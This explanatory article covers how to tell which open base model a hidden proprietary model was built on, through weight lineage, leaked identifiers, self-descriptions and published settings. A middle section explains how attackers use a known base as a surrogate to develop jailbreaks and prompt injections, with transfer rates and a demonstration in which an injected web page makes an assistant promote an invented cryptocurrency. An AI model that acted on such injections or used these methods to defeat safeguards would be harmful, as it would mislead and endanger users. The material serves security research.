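# Identifying which open base model a deployed proprietary model was fine-tuned from

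## What does it mean to say that a hidden model was built on a particular base?

A large language model turns input text into output text using a fixed program and a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Finding good weights from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so many companies start from weights that another developer has published. They train those weights further for their own purposes and sell the result under a new name, often without saying where it began. The published starting point is the *base model*. A *derivative* is any model made by training, merging or compressing a base model's weights, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Saying that a hidden model has a particular base means that its weights began as the weights in a particular published file.

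Suppose a company sells Clausewright, an invented assistant that reviews contracts. The company downloaded Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained it on annotated contracts, and compressed it. It now sells access through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to a server and gets text back. The brochure mentions only a "proprietary legal model". Real companies also build products this way, and some disclose it. *Tenet Research Preview*, an announcement from the legal software company Harvey, describes its Tenet model as Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with further training on legal work. Wu (2026) lists several more such products, including the coding model Composer 2, in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a survey for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

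### From base to product

Every such model begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them, over billions or trillions of words, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. *Tokens* are words or fragments of words, and the *tokenizer* is the fixed procedure that cuts text into them. At each step the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits z into probabilities by dividing exp(zᵢ) for each token i by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. A token's *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69.

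The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens before it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) writes θ for the full set of weights and notes that, for a given θ and a given text, the log-probabilities are the same however the service picks its words. In practice, rounding on real servers changes them slightly. Harvey and its training partner, for example, had to narrow the gap between the values their training and serving software computed for the same model.

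*Fine-tuning* starts from existing weights θ and adjusts them until a chosen set of answers becomes more probable. The result is θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where D is the dataset and c the training settings. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it may change each one very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares models by the cosine between their weights, which is 1 when two long lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when the lists are unrelated. Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, has a cosine of 0.9998 with its base. A copy of Mistral 7B and an unrelated model of the same shape have a cosine of 0.003.

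Another method, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the base's weights unchanged and trains a small *adapter* beside them. In the usual form, LoRA, the adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product the software adds to one of the base's large matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-64 adapter for that matrix, whose two matrices are each 64 numbers wide, holds about 524,000, or 3% as many. Harvey trained a rank-64 adapter over the whole of Kimi K3. A vendor can serve the adapter next to the base or merge it into the base. The function *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model*, in the training software of the US company Thinking Machines, merges the two and saves one complete model. The saved file contains no separate adapter, but every matrix in it is still the base's matrix plus a small change.

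*Continued pretraining* resumes next-token prediction on a large amount of new text, such as computer code, and usually changes the weights more than a light fine-tune does. *Reinforcement learning* has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Harvey used about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, each graded on about 50 points on average, and the trained model completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as plain Kimi K3. So a derivative can behave quite differently from its base, but its weights change much less. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier work, HuRef, which found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback barely change the direction of the weight vector.

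*Merging* combines the weights of several models without any training. The models typically share a base B, and a merge can follow a formula such as W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B), where W₁ and W₂ are the parents' weights and the λs set the proportions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* leaves merges out of its family trees because a merged model has two or more parents. *Quantization* stores the same weights with fewer digits; *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the conversion from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers as one of the most common cases. Coarser rounding changes the weights measurably. In Bin Adil and Aamir's measurements, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B has a cosine of 0.998 with the original, so a compressed copy with no new training can lie further from its base than a light fine-tune.

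Vendors chain these steps together. A model's *lineage* is the chain of weights it descends from, and a *checkpoint* is one exact saved set of weights along that chain. Clausewright's base, the Instruct model, is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B, so Clausewright has a parent and a grandparent, and a test that identifies either one has found a true ancestor. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced derivations among 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing weights. Supervised fine-tunes accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16%, quantized copies for 4%, and models with two or more series of derivations for 7%.

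Even public models often have no record of their base. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field where an uploader can name the base, and lists four possible relations to it: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent, according to a count that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Clausewright has no such field, because its maker publishes no weights.

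### What a customer can see

A customer reaches Clausewright at an *endpoint*, a network address where a model answers requests. The endpoint always returns text. It often also returns the number of tokens in the request and the answer, because vendors bill by the token, but some channels leave these counts out. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, had to stop auditing one anonymous model early because its channel supplied no usable counts. A few endpoints also return log-probabilities, usually only for the most likely tokens.

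With *black-box access*, a tester sees only a model's answers. *White-box access* means having the weights. The tester of a hidden derivative normally has black-box access to the product and white-box access to the candidate bases, which are open to download. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) work this way in *STEMMA*, reading logits from the candidate and only generated text from the suspect.

An endpoint's responses also depend on more than the model. The vendor may add hidden instructions to every request, insert documents from a search, or increase the randomness with which the server picks words. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the term "model instance" for the weights together with their deployment settings, and count two instances as related whenever their weights are identical or linked by derivation. Clausewright's ancestry is thus the same even if it introduces itself as Clausewright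 and refuses to discuss anything but leases.

### Four relations, one of them descent

A model descends from another only if it was made from that model's weights, however much else the two have in common. The annotators who worked for Longpre and colleagues followed this rule. They counted a model as derived if its maker trained, quantized or merged another model's weights, but not if the model only used the same architecture or code.

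A *shared tokenizer* is weaker evidence, because a developer can reuse a tokenizer in an entirely new model. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did this with GLM-5.3-Flash, which Xi describes as a fully new architecture with the tokenizer of the GLM-5 generation. The match correctly indicates the developer and the generation, but does not establish that any weights passed from one model to the other.

Two models with a *shared architecture* have the same arrangement of layers and matrices, but their weights can be wholly independent. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares two small models that use the same Llama design, with 1.1 and 1.24 billion weights. The makers of TinyLlama-1.1B trained it from scratch. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 (cutting parts out of a larger trained network) and then training what remained to imitate a larger model. Llama 3.1 is therefore an ancestor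 of Llama 3.2 1B but not of TinyLlama.

Meta's last step was *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs, which is the relation people most easily mistake for descent. The student picks up some of the teacher's knowledge, style and habits, but none of its weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is named after both its teacher and its base. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on answers from its own model, R1. The student's base is Qwen, even if its answers sound like DeepSeek's. When *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared its weights with those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score for common ancestry stayed between 0.999 and 1.000, on a scale where 1 is a full match.

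Inkling, the first open-weight model from Thinking Machines, shows even more clearly that these relations are separate. Wu reports that the company did not start from a Chinese base, that Inkling's architecture largely follows DeepSeek V3, and that the first round of fine-tuning used synthetic data from open models including Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) confirms the use of Kimi data. The architecture is not a full copy of DeepSeek V3's, since Raschka, in notes on the release, points to short convolutions in every block and an unusual way of encoding word positions. Neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2.5 is Inkling's base, but a test that looked only at behaviour could detect the influence of the Kimi data and wrongly identify Kimi K2.5 as the base.

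Public argument often conflates these relations. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, compares American complaints that Chinese companies copied US models by distillation with American products built on Chinese open weights, and treats both practices as borrowing. Both may well be borrowing, but of the two, only the American products are derivatives.

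### How exact an answer can be

An answer to the question of Clausewright's base can name a model family, such as Qwen, or a specific file. Xi grades attributions on four levels, which apply to Clausewright as follows.

| Level | Answer for Clausewright | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Qwen, from Alibaba | Which generation |
| Version line | Qwen2.5 | Which size, and whether general, coding or mathematical |
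| Variant | The 14-billion-weight Instruct model | Which of several closely related releases |
| Exact checkpoint | The original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct file | Nothing about the base |

The last step, identifying the exact checkpoint, is the hardest because Alibaba also published Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M and an 8-bit copy of the Instruct model, and Clausewright's maker could have started from any of the three. Xi says this step is rarely possible and allows a fifth outcome, "cannot attribute", when the evidence is inconclusive.

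Testers also ask two different questions: which base Clausewright was built on (*identification*), and whether it was built on a particular base named in advance (*verification*). Zhang and colleagues do verification, using a method that scores one source and one suspect as a pair. Anyone can turn verification into identification by running the test on every candidate, but each extra candidate adds another chance of error. Suppose a test wrongly reports a match for one unrelated model in a hundred, and the errors are independent. Testing a hundred unrelated models would then yield at least one false match with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

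Identification also depends on the list of candidates. A *closed-set* method must choose from the list. If the list held only Llama and Mistral models, it would assign Clausewright to one of them, perhaps with a high score. An *open-set* method can also answer "none of these", which is a substantive finding and differs from having too little evidence to say. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool has separate verdicts for these two cases, "no match" and "insufficient".

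### Who asks

How exact the answer must be, and how much harm a mistake does, depend on who wants the answer. A licensor, a developer who published weights under conditions, wants to know whether a product breaks those conditions. This usually requires identifying at least the variant, since licences can differ between releases of one family. A false match means accusing an innocent company. Bin Adil and Aamir treat false accusations as the worst failure an identification tool can have and accept missed detections to avoid them.

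Zhang and colleagues mention unsafe behaviours, biases and vulnerabilities that pass from a model to its descendants, so an auditor who knows of a flaw in one release needs to know which products were built on it. Customers ask about the base out of similar caution, and sometimes because of its country of origin. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* stressed that Tenet uses Chinese open weights for privileged legal work. Knowing the model family is enough to identify the country of origin, but it doesn't show who receives the customer's documents, because a vendor can run the weights on its own servers without sending anything to the company that published them.

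An attacker wants the base as a *surrogate*, a model they have full access to and can study in place of the hidden one. A wrong guess wastes some of the attacker's time and computing power, but they can download the next candidate for free.

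## What does an attacker gain from knowing the base?

An attacker who knows that Clausewright began as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct can test attacks on a downloaded copy of that model and try only the successful ones on the product. Researchers have measured the benefit mainly with two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its maker trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or a contract, and that the model follows as if its user had written it. An input developed on one model *transfers* if it also works on another.

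### The surrogate argument

Many strong attacks rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each of a calculation's inputs would change the result, so an attacker can use it to find changes to a model's input that would bring the model closer to a chosen answer. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so an outsider cannot compute Clausewright's. The attacker could still adjust inputs by trial and error, but that can take many requests, which cost money and may alert the vendor.

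Anyone can download the base and compute its gradients, but these help against the derivative only if the two models process text in much the same way. This is likely after light fine-tuning, which barely changes the weights. To test the resemblance, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, collected jailbreaks for Llama 2 7B and recorded the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict which jailbreaks would also work on fine-tuned derivatives. From about the 15th layer onward, the classifier was right roughly 75% of the time or more on derivatives it had not seen in training, even when the unseen derivative was the only one that specialised in mathematics.

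Inputs worked out on the base may therefore also succeed on the derivative. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) point out in *LLMmap* that the attacker then contacts the product only to identify its model and deliver the finished input, which leaves the vendor fewer requests to notice. They add that an attacker who learns that an application runs on a closed model such as GPT-4o can practise through OpenAI's own API, where the application's request limits don't apply. Knowing the exact release also lets an attacker look up its known flaws.

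### Early evidence from image classifiers

Researchers tested this reasoning on image classifiers before chat models. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) built four classifiers from public "teacher" models. They copied a teacher's layers, added a new final layer, and trained some or all of the resulting network on a smaller set of images. Then, using only the teacher, they altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. They counted how often the new classifier mistook an altered photograph for a particular wrong person or object.

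The attack worked 92.6% of the time on a face recogniser and 95.9% on an iris recogniser, both of which kept 15 of their teacher's 16 layers unchanged. It worked 43.7% of the time on a traffic-sign classifier that kept 10 of 16 layers, and 1.1% on a flower classifier with all 50 layers retrained. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the rates for the traffic-sign and flower classifiers rose to 95.4% and 37.3%.

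But knowing the right base was not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also used a standard attack to make images designed to change the teacher's final decision, and fewer than 0.3% of them caused a mistake in the new classifiers. The new classifiers had different final layers and categories, so an attack had to exploit the layers they shared with the teacher.

The team knew the teacher in those tests, but next they tried to identify an unknown one. For each candidate, they prepared an image that the candidate's layers turn into nearly all zeros. The scores of a classifier built on that teacher then depend almost entirely on the constants in its final layer, and are unusually similar across categories. This distinguished all seven teachers in the test, and even two releases of Google's InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights. The team then built classifiers with tools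 from Google, Microsoft and the PyTorch project, leaving the copied layers unchanged. They identified each teacher correctly and fooled the classifiers 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0% of the time, respectively.

Another PyTorch classifier, with every layer lightly retrained, still failed 87.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little the retraining had changed the weights. That is plausible, but this classifier also had only two categories, ants and bees, compared with the flower classifier's 102, so any mistake it made was the one the attacker wanted.

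Their identification method needed the classifier's scores, but many services return only a label. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs only labels. It uses pairs of different images that one candidate teacher represents almost identically, because a classifier built on that teacher tends to give both images the same label. With 100 pairs per candidate, the method ranked the right teacher first for all 126 classifiers built from seven listed teachers. It was less reliable when no listed teacher was correct. It correctly named no teacher for 13 of 18 classifiers built on an unlisted one and for 31 of 36 trained from scratch, but it wrongly named a teacher for the other ten. Accuracy also tended to fall as the researchers retrained more of the copied layers.

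Chen and colleagues instead used the identification to copy the product. They trained imitations of four classifiers on the originals' labels, starting from various public teachers. With at least 10,000 queries, an imitation that started from the original's own teacher was more accurate and agreed with the original more often than one that started from a different teacher. The same might hold for a rival who distils Clausewright's answers into the right base, although Chen and colleagues tested only images.

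Other attacks on image classifiers needed little beyond the base. *Headless Horseman* (2020) lowered one classifier's accuracy by more than 40% without using its final layer, and *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* needed only the public pretrained model. An attacker could therefore attack a classifier built on a public base without the vendor's private training data.

### Evidence from language models

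Pasquini and colleagues identified a language model and then attacked it. They set up HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web, on their own machines and ran it on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct with a randomly chosen set of hidden instructions. After eight questions through the chat window, their classifier ranked the correct version first. They downloaded that version, used it to develop a prompt injection, and placed the text in a simulated web page. When the assistant retrieved the page, it promoted an invented cryptocurrency to the user.

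The demonstration shows that the two stages can be combined, but it is a single success, with no comparison against an injection developed on a different model. The hidden model was also Phi-3-mini itself, so the surrogate was an exact copy of the target. A derivative would be harder to identify. Pasquini and colleagues examined five fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 8B and found that they had drifted from the base's pattern of answers by varying amounts, with a medical model drifting furthest.

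*One Leak Away* supplies the missing test on derivatives, but assumes that the attacker has already identified the parent. The attacker has the parent's weights but never sees an answer from the derivative. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight open chat models in five ways, on general instructions, programming or mathematics. They then tried 100 harmful requests, of a kind that all these models almost always refuse when asked plainly. They counted a transferred input as a success only if a separate judging model found that it had worked on both the parent and the derivative.

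The table gives success rates for GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack, averaged over the five derivatives of each base. The last column is for inputs optimized jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a derivative of Llama 2 7B.

| Base of the derivatives | With the derivative's own weights | With the base's weights only | With Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
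| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

An attacker with only the base achieved 32% to 56% of the success possible with the derivative's own weights. Tan and colleagues also tried each base's inputs on the other bases' derivatives, and found that inputs transferred significantly better from a derivative's own parent than from unrelated models.

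The paper's own method is much stronger. It uses the parent together with other derivatives of the same parent, which an attacker can make or download, and it succeeded in 62.6% to 89.0% of attempts. It beat GCG run with full access to the derivative in all eight groups, although a different full-access method did better in four of them. The new method also worked after changes that vendors commonly make. It succeeded 66% to 85% of the time on derivatives made with adapters, 54% to 76% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 57% to 86% on quantized copies.

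These derivatives were close to their parents, since most were fine-tuned in a single pass over 8,000 to 80,000 examples. The team varied the length and strength of the fine-tuning for one base and saw little effect, but did not test continued pretraining. Success fell to between 52% and 64% on derivatives of two models with 70 billion weights. The team trained only adapters at that size, so the result may not hold for large models whose makers retrain all the weights.

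Transfer can also fail completely. In *Snare* (2026), jailbreaks that worked well on base models from three families never succeeded on the same models with an added adapter trained specifically to resist this kind of attack. Ordinary adapters gave no such protection in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The adapters' purpose probably explains most of the difference, though Tan and colleagues also used a stronger attack.

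### How close the guess must be

Knowing the base helps an attacker because a fine-tuned model is usually similar internally to its base. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer when it is strong on the source model and when the source and target models represent text in similar ways. Models from one developer may also be similar without either descending from the other, so how precisely an attacker must identify the base varies between model families.

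For Qwen3, knowing only the model family would help an attacker considerably. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested injections made with GCG on Qwen3-4B against other models, using only tasks where the method had worked on Qwen3-4B. The injections succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 24.7% on Qwen3-32B and 24.4% on the far larger Qwen3-235B, though neither of the larger models is derived from Qwen3-4B. The rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.9%.

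For Llama 2, knowing the model family without the size did not help the attacker. As the table shows, inputs from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B succeeded 40.2% of the time on derivatives of Llama 2 7B but 0.6% of the time on derivatives of Llama 2 13B. They succeeded far more often than that on derivatives of DeepSeek 7B and Baichuan2 7B, which come from other developers. Llama 2 13B is a difficult target in general, but GCG still succeeded 29.6% of the time when it used that model's weights.

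So an attacker who knows only that Clausewright comes from the Qwen2.5 line should expect to try several sizes. Choosing between close relatives of the same size may matter less. Tan and colleagues made inputs using one derivative of Llama 2 7B and tried them on other derivatives of the same model, with moderate but consistent success. If Clausewright's maker started from the original Instruct file and the attacker downloads the 1M version, the attack will probably still work sometimes, but less often than with the exact base. None of these experiments measured transfer between those two versions.

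Knowing the exact checkpoint is essential when a flaw exists in only one release. Chen and colleagues planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that forces a chosen wrong answer, in copies of some base image models. They then tried to distinguish classifiers built on these copies from those built on the clean originals. Their method identified the right base model for 19 of 27 classifiers built on a backdoored copy and 15 of 27 built on a clean original. Attackers hoping to use the trigger would have chosen the wrong target fairly often, and auditors looking for it would have missed some backdoored classifiers and flagged some clean ones.

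How much a wrong guess matters depends on the attack. With GCG, inputs from the wrong base can be nearly useless, as the 0.6% and 1.4% in the table show. With Tan and colleagues' stronger method, inputs from a wrong parent still often succeeded more than 60% of the time, though the right parent was usually best. Inputs from Qwen 7B even did better on a derivative of DeepSeek 7B than on Qwen's own. Inputs from Llama 2 13B did poorly on derivatives of other bases, succeeding about 37% of the time on average. A security team that tests its own product with the wrong surrogate may also mistake a failure to transfer for evidence that the product is safe.

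### Whether identification is a precondition

Pasquini and colleagues compare identifying the model to reconnaissance, the stage of a conventional attack in which an intruder finds out what software a machine runs. An attacker can skip this step when there are few popular bases and try them all, although the comparison suggests that identification has to come first. Tan and colleagues report that making one input on Llama 2 7B took about ten minutes with GCG, and about three with their own method after a short one-time setup. At the GCG rate, making one input on each of their eight bases would take about 80 minutes, and larger models would take longer. Identifying the base first saves work and reduces the attacker's exposure, because most of the inputs sent to the product would otherwise come from wrong bases and give the vendor more failed attempts to notice.

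Trying every candidate can also reveal the base, since a successful transfer is evidence of descent. Suppose a hidden model is equally likely to descend from Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, and an input made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B succeeds against it. By the rates in the table, that success is about 29 times (40.2/1.4) as likely if the model descends from Llama 2 7B as if it descends from Llama 3 8B. If the alternative is Baichuan2 7B, the ratio is only about 1.8 (40.2/21.8), so the attacker needs many more trials. A single failure is weak evidence in either case, because even inputs from the right base fail more often than not. Stronger methods produce inputs that also work on unrelated models, which makes a success less informative about the base but also makes knowing the base less important.

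Some attacks don't require knowing the base. An attacker can refine an input by querying the product directly, though this takes many requests that the provider can see. Ready-made jailbreaks require neither a surrogate nor any feedback. Tan and colleagues tried three on the same 100 requests as in the table. The highest success rate on any group of derivatives was 25.4%, on derivatives of Llama 2 13B, where GCG with the correct parent succeeded 9.4% of the time. Other jailbreaks transfer widely. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), inputs developed on Alibaba's Qwen-Max succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on three OpenAI models and one from DeepSeek. However, rates from different papers are hard to compare because each depends on how the researchers judged success. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* warns that weak judges greatly overstate transfer.

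An attacker can also make a surrogate without knowing the base. The same work found that distilling a target's harmless answers into another model improves the transfer of jailbreaks to that target. Distillation requires collecting enough answers to train on, whereas an attacker who knows the base can download a model closely related to the target.

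## What do the service's own names, settings and self-descriptions give away?

The evidence about a hidden model's base that is easiest to gather requires no access to weights and hardly any testing. Engineers sometimes leave the base's name in the service's traffic, vendors publish limits that an outsider can compare with those of known models, and anyone can ask the model what it is.

### A name left in the traffic

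Anysphere, the US company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched its model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credited the model's quality to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not name the base model. Co-founder Aman Sanger told a reporter that the training data was exclusively code, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). That can only have been true of the training Anysphere did itself, because the base was a general-purpose model.

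A developer known as Fynn found the base within hours. As VentureBeat reports, Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a debugging program and saw a request for a model with this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

The middle part stands for Kimi K2.5, with "p" as the decimal point, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. "0317" is probably a date, March 17, two days before the launch. "s515" may be a training step, and "fast" matches the faster variant that Cursor offers by default. Fynn noted that this kind of inspection had been blocked for the previous model, Composer 1.5. Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

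Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the base the same day. He said about a quarter of the final model's compute went into training the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. In a 20 March reply that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", and explained that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

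Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after comparing it with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It then continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, before using reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The identifier showed the correct base but only part of the training. Fynn's conclusion that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" left out the continued pretraining.

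Descent depends on the starting weights, not on compute, so Robinson's figure does not mean that Kimi K2.5 is a quarter of Composer 2's ancestry. All of Composer 2's weights started from Kimi K2.5 except those in a few extra layers, which Cursor trained from scratch to speed up text generation. Compute is also a poor measure of how much the weights changed. After each step of reinforcement learning, Cursor sent only the changes in the weights to its servers, and these compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with over a trillion weights. Many small steps can still add up to a large change.

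An internal name is only text that an engineer typed, so it can be out of date or deliberately false. Fynn's find was convincing because Cursor had apparently not meant customers to see the name, and it became conclusive when both companies confirmed it. Names that a seller advertises deserve less trust. Xi cites an audit of unofficial endpoints advertised as serving well-known models, where about 46% of the fingerprint checks failed.

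Outsiders can't count on such a slip. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is "hard to track". The committees could ask Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash for briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), but a customer or rival usually can't.

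### Asking the model

Pasquini and colleagues tried direct questions such as "what model are you?" on a range of models. Only a small subset, mostly open-weight ones, could give their name or origin, and these usually gave just the family. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 was the only one to give its exact version. Others answered with the name of a different model or company:

| Model | Maker | Name given in its answers |
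|---|---|---|
| aya-23-35B | Cohere | Coral, Sophia |
| aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral |
| DeciLM-7B-instruct | Deci | MOSS, FudanNLP Lab |
| Platypus2-70B-instruct | garage-bAInd | Open Assistant |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-8x7B-DPO | Nous Research | ChatGPT |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| openchat-3.6-8b-20240522 | OpenChat | ChatGPT |
| openchat_3.5 | OpenChat | ChatGPT |
| falcon-40b-instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
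| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| gemma-7b-it | Google | LaMBDA, ChatBox |
| gemma-1.1-2b-it | Google | Jasper, Codex, Google Assistant |
| gemma-1.1-7b-it | Google | Jasper, GPT-3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | DeepMind |

A few of these answers named another model from the same company. Coral is another Cohere model, and LaMDA is an older Google one. But eight of the 14 models named OpenAI or one of its products. OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3, GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so the makers of these eight could not have downloaded them as a base.

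A model has no record of where its weights came from, so when a user asks who made it, it gives whichever name its training has made most probable. Developers often fine-tune on conversations written by another model. Some of these contain sentences such as "I am ChatGPT, a model trained by OpenAI", and the new model learns to repeat them. Pasquini and colleagues say this is usually why a model misidentifies itself, and that the conversations typically come from OpenAI's models.

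A model's answer about its identity is therefore evidence about the text it was trained on. The answer could as easily name a model whose outputs were in that text as the model it was fine-tuned from. If Clausewright answered that it was ChatGPT, Qwen would still be a plausible base. A vendor can also put any name in the hidden instructions, or suppress the answer, as the operator of an anonymous model called Ox Alpha apparently did.

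Newer models can name their maker correctly but reveal little else. Xi asked GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash the same questions in August 2026, and both answered that they were GLM by Z.ai, a name that Zhipu AI uses. Those answers were correct but did not distinguish the two versions. GLM-5.3-Flash also gave its context window, the most text it can handle at once, as 128,000 tokens, but the published figure is 1,310,720.

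Self-descriptions are more useful for casting doubt on a label than for identifying the model. In one experiment, Xi set up an endpoint labelled GLM-5.3 that passed questions to Kimi K2. Its answers named Kimi and Moonshot, which was enough to raise suspicion about the label but not to prove which model was behind the endpoint.

A model's false answer about its identity can still help identify it if the tester knows which models give that answer. Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, for example, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly calls itself Phi. Pasquini and colleagues therefore kept "Who created you?" as one of several useful questions, and compared the answers with those of known models rather than taking them as true.

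### Matching the published settings

Platforms that sell access to many models publish a record for each one, typically listing its context window, maximum answer length, input modalities (such as text, images or video) and reasoning options. An outsider can look for known models with the same settings as the hidden one.

Xi did this for Ox Alpha, using the 422 models then on the platform OpenRouter. The numbers fell as follows:

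| Settings that had to match | Models left |
|---|---|
| None | 422 |
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Also an output limit of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
| Also the same reasoning options | 3 |
| Also text, image and video input | 1 |

The last step apparently matched Ox Alpha only to itself. Xi elsewhere lists the group of three as Ox Alpha, GLM-5.3 and an entry for the latest GLM, and notes that Ox Alpha's public counterpart did not declare video input. The model behind the codename, GLM-5.3-Flash, was not yet public, so no search of the catalogue could have found it. The match with GLM-5.3 did point to the right developer and version line, and Xi sensibly took the group of six forward for further tests.

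Settings can identify a model only if the published records are accurate. To check their accuracy, Xi collected 20 anonymous releases from 2025 and 2026 and found ten with both an archived launch record and a known identity. The table compares their declared context windows with the official ones. For Healer Alpha, Xi also compared the kinds of input.

| Anonymous release | Declared window (tokens) | Later identity | Official window, where Xi lists it | Result |
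|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | 1,048,576 | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | Small difference |
| Optimus Alpha | 1,048,576 | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | Small difference |
| Sonoma Dusk Alpha | 2,000,000 | xAI's Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Exact |
| Sherlock Think Alpha | 1,840,000 | xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.8 million | Exact |
| Hunter Alpha | 1,048,576 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 million | Exact |
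| Healer Alpha | 262,144 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni | – | Exact |
| Polaris Alpha | 262,144 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 400,000 | Partial |
| Pony Alpha | 200,000 | Zhipu AI's GLM-5 | 200,000 | Exact |
| Andromeda Alpha | 128,000 | NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 VL | – | Exact |
| Bert-Nebulon Alpha | 256,000 | Mistral Large 3 | – | Exact |

Seven records matched exactly, two differed slightly, one matched in part, and none pointed to the wrong vendor. A match counts as exact if rounding in the official figure could account for the gap, so Sherlock Think Alpha is exact with a gap of about 2%, while Quasar Alpha's gap of 0.1% counts as a difference. The partial match, Polaris Alpha, seems to reflect a change between the preview and the finished product. Because of such changes, Xi compares archived launch records, where they exist, with specifications from the same period. An early version of the study used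 later models for the comparison and found only one exact match in seven, which rose to five with the right specifications.

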